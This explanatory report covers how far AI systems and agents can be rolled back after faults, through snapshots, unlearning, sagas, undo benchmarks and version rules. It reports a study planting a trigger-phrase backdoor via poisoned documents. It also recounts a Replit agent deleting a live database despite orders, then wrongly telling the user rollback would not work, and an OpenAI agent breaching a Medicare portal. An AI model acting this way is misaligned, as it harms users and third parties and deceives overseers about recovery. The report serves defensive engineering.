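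In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 malicious documents could plant a hidden fault in language models of very different sizes. The fault made a model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a certain phrase. Models trained on more data needed no more malicious documents than those trained on less. A filter that removes 95% of the malicious documents could therefore leave enough for the attack to work.

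Even accurate records may reflect the faulty version's behaviour. For example, a bank whose model wrongly rejects most applicants from one district will collect few repayment records there.

Engineers can also try machine unlearning, which aims to remove the bad data's influence from the trained weights. This would be the quickest repair, but the evidence for it is poor. Pawelczyk and colleagues (2024) poisoned image classifiers and language models and found that several practical unlearning methods failed to remove the effects, even with a fairly large amount of computation. Deeb and Roger (2024) tested methods for removing facts from language models. When they then trained the models on some of the removed facts, accuracy on the others returned to 88% of its original level, so much of the information had evidently stayed in the weights.

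| Method | Good learning kept | What the operator needs | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore day 9 | Everything up to day 9 | A clean snapshot | Losing 30 days of learning |
| Retrain from day 9 | Nearly all | The original data, and a way to find the bad part | Missing some bad data |
| Unlearn from day 40 | Potentially nearly all | The bad data, and a reliable method | Hiding the fault without removing it |

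The first two methods work well together because the operator can restore day 9 at once, retrain in the background, and switch to the retrained model when it passes the tests. Unlearning is hard to recommend for a serious fault until somebody can show that the data's influence is gone.

### Undoing what an agent has done

Restoring an agent does not cancel the orders it has placed. In 1987, the computer scientists Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed a way to handle long database jobs that may fail halfway. They divided each job, which they called a saga, into small transactions, T₁ to Tₙ, and paired each Tᵢ with a compensating transaction, Cᵢ, that reverses its effect. If the saga fails after step j, the system runs Cⱼ, then Cⱼ₋₁, and so on back to C₁.

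Compensation often leaves something behind. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, use the example of an agent that books a holiday. With an invented cancellation fee, three of its steps might look like this:

| Step | If the trip falls through | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Hold a seat on a flight | The agent releases the hold | Nothing |
| Reserve a hotel room | The agent cancels and pays $40 | The lost $40 |
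| Email the customer that the trip is confirmed | The agent sends a correction | Anything the customer did after reading the first email |

The first step is reversible, the second is compensable, and the third is irreversible. Suppose the agent also has to rent a car but none is available. If it has already sent the email, the customer may have booked time off work. If it saves the email for last, the failure costs only $40.

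Atomix enforces this order. It lets the agent make reservations immediately but holds back the email until every other step has succeeded. In a test with 1,000 irreversible messages, it blocked all 500 that should not have gone out and released all 500 that should. This works only if someone has correctly labelled the message as irreversible.

Mohammadi and colleagues also made 30% of an agent's tool calls fail during simulated customer-service work. With Atomix, the agent completed 57% of 30 tasks without leaving errors behind. With a saga system and most other alternatives, it completed at most 7%. Restoring a checkpoint and replaying the work raised this to 53%, but restoring a checkpoint cannot undo an email that has already been sent.

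Someone also has to write the compensating steps. *SagaLLM* (2025) adapts sagas to groups of AI agents. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) objects that SagaLLM uses a language model to find the compensating operation for each tool, and the model may invent a wrong one. A wrong compensation, such as refunding the wrong customer, adds a second error to the first.

### How many actions an agent can take back

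Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, classified 536 tools that agents can use. Of the 203 that change something, they labelled 115 (57%) as irreversible and only 31 as fully restorable. They produced these draft labels with AI assistance. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the tools, also with AI assistance, only 75 received the same label as in the draft, while 67 received a more pessimistic one and six a more optimistic one. The draft may therefore understate how hard the tools' effects are to undo.

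An action that can be undone may still be hard to reverse safely once somebody else has worked on the same file. In one experiment, an agent edited a document and a person then changed a different paragraph. Restoring the earlier file removed the agent's edit but also erased the person's work, in all four versions of the test. A merge that compared the original, the agent's version and the current file removed only the agent's edit. When both changes were on the same line, the software left the decision to a person.

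Agents also recover poorly when they are unsure what they have already done. In *UndoBench*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) let agents carry out an action, such as charging a customer, then withheld the confirmation. Gemini 3.8 Flash completed 81% of the tasks when nothing went wrong. When a confirmation went missing and the agent simply tried again, it recovered in only 21% of the tasks it could normally do. In 66% of all trials, it repeated an action that had already succeeded.

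If each request carries a fixed reference, the receiving server can recognise a repeat and ignore it. With such checks on every server, Gemini and a second model, GLM-5.2, had a combined recovery rate of 97%. But when the fault occurred halfway through a multi-step change, references on individual requests never led to a recovery. The tests used simulated services and only 12 workflows, four of which tested these halfway faults, so the rates could be quite different elsewhere.

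The reference that identifies a payment has to come from software outside the model. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) restored an agent to a point just before a payment it had already made. In all ten trials, the agent paid again with a new reference, so the simulated bank treated the request as a separate payment. Ten trials without a restore produced no duplicates. Zheng and colleagues also surveyed 12 widely used agent frameworks and found none that ensures an action happens exactly once.

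More careful recording by the agent does not help much. Wu and colleagues interrupted 96 workflows between an outside action and the agent's record of it. When the agent acted first and recorded afterwards, 90 of them later repeated the action or failed in another way. When it recorded first, 93 failed, typically because the restored agent skipped an action that had never happened. The outside service has to recognise repeated actions or tell the agent what it has already done.

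Another approach is to refuse any action that has no known way to be reversed. In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) built a gate that searches for a sequence of steps to reverse each action and blocks the action if it finds none. They tested it with six models in three kinds of customer service, and average task scores rose in eight of the 18 combinations. The largest gains were for weaker models handling airline bookings, where the two strongest models' scores fell. Because the scores measure completed tasks and not prevented harm, the gate may be more valuable than they show, but it clearly blocks a good deal of useful work.

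Undo works best when everything an agent can change belongs to one operator. The review *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) describes STRATUS, a group of agents that repair faults in cloud services. If a repair fails, STRATUS returns the service to a safe earlier state. On two benchmarks, it succeeded at least 1.5 times as often as earlier agents, perhaps because it did not have to get a repair right the first time.

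### A deleted database and a breached portal

In July 2025, technology entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application with an AI agent from the software company Replit. Although Lemkin had told the agent to change nothing, it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, Fortune (2025) reported. The agent wrote that a rollback would not work, but Lemkin tried one anyway and recovered the data.

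The Stack pointed out that, according to Replit's documentation at the time, a rollback also reverted database changes. The user had believed the agent instead. Operators should therefore use documentation and drills to learn what can be recovered, since the agent that caused the damage may be wrong about how to repair it.

Lemkin's company, SaaStr, thought the biggest problem was that development and live data shared one database. Replit has since separated the two. According to Replit's documentation, a rollback now leaves the database unchanged by default, and users restore the live database through a separate procedure. The separation makes it harder for an agent to destroy live data, but it also means one rollback no longer restores everything.

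Lemkin's records could be recovered because a copy existed. Coker (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that an OpenAI agent broke into the Australian government's Medicare Statistics Portal in June 2026 and accessed public and non-public files. Reading a file does not alter it, so restoring the portal from a backup would not undo the access. Restoring the agent would not delete any copies it had made or passed on.

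The available responses all compensate for the breach. OpenAI could delete its copies, check that none had reached its logs or training data, and tell the owner what the agent had seen. The owner could close the gap and warn anyone affected. These steps help most when taken quickly, but *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026) reports that OpenAI took months to disclose the breach.

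### When security rules forbid the older version

A rollback requires reinstalling an old version, which engineers who protect software updates often try to prevent. An old version may contain a security hole that a later one fixed. It still carries the maker's genuine digital signature, so an attacker who can reinstall it can reopen the hole. Many phones and other devices therefore store a minimum version number and will not run anything older.

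Suppose a robot drives badly on version 7 of its software, while version 6 drives well but has a security flaw that lets attackers take control. If the robot allows version 6 to be installed, attackers can install it too, but if it blocks version 6, the maker cannot roll back.

The usual solution is to reissue the old behaviour as a new version. The maker takes the driving software from version 6, adds the security fix, signs the result and releases it as version 8. The robot accepts it because its version number is higher. This protects the robot but takes time, because engineers have to test the new combination. A maker can save time by preparing this package before it releases version 7. It can also wait until a new version has proved reliable before raising the minimum version number stored on the robot. During that short period, both the maker and an attacker can return the robot to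 the old version.

Restoring an AI agent can bring back old permissions. Zheng and colleagues found that restoring an agent to an earlier state brought back a manager's single-use approval that the agent had already used. A server that checked only whether the approval was genuine accepted it again in both trials, while a server that kept its own list of used approvals rejected it. The minimum allowed version, the list of used approvals and the list of cancelled passwords should therefore stay outside the snapshot, so that a rollback cannot reset them.

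### Weights that people have already downloaded

Once a developer has published a model's weights, it cannot roll back the copies other people have downloaded. In April 2024, researchers at Microsoft released WizardLM-2, a language model, and withdrew it about a day later because they had missed a required test for toxic output. By then, people had downloaded the files and posted copies elsewhere.

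A developer who has released a model's weights openly can publish a corrected version and ask people to switch, but cannot make them do so. The people most likely to keep the original include those who want its faults. The developer therefore has to test before release for any fault they would not be willing to leave in circulation permanently, whereas the developer of a hosted model can release a little early and roll back if necessary.

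### Measuring what a rollback leaves behind

An operator could measure how completely a rollback restores a system by running two copies of the system on the same recorded requests, with simulated outside services. One copy keeps the good version throughout. The other receives a deliberately faulty update, runs it for a week, and then goes through a normal rollback. Any lasting difference between the two is something the rollback failed to restore.

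Two identical copies of a language model give different answers by chance, so the test needs a third copy, which also keeps the good version, to measure how often unchanged copies disagree. Suppose the two unchanged copies disagree on 8% of requests, and the restored copy disagrees with each of them on 10%. Detecting this difference would take about 3,200 requests per comparison, by the formula used earlier for comparing groups of users. The operator should also count the bad records that remain, the good records lost, and the outside actions that the restored copy repeats or skips.

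If larger snapshots brought the restored copy close to the unchanged ones, that would support the engineers who want to save more. If the differences came mostly from outside services, larger snapshots would not help, and operators would do better to hold back irreversible actions and ask those services to recognise repeated requests.

The test cannot include real users, so operators also need records from real incidents. For each incident, they could publish how many of the faulty version's actions they fully reversed, how many they compensated for and at what cost, and how many they could do nothing about. An agent that takes 10,000 actions a day, 1% of them irreversible, leaves 400 permanent effects if a fault lasts four days and 3,000 if it lasts 30. An operator who finds 3,000 unacceptable has to detect faults sooner or let the agent take fewer irreversible actions without approval.
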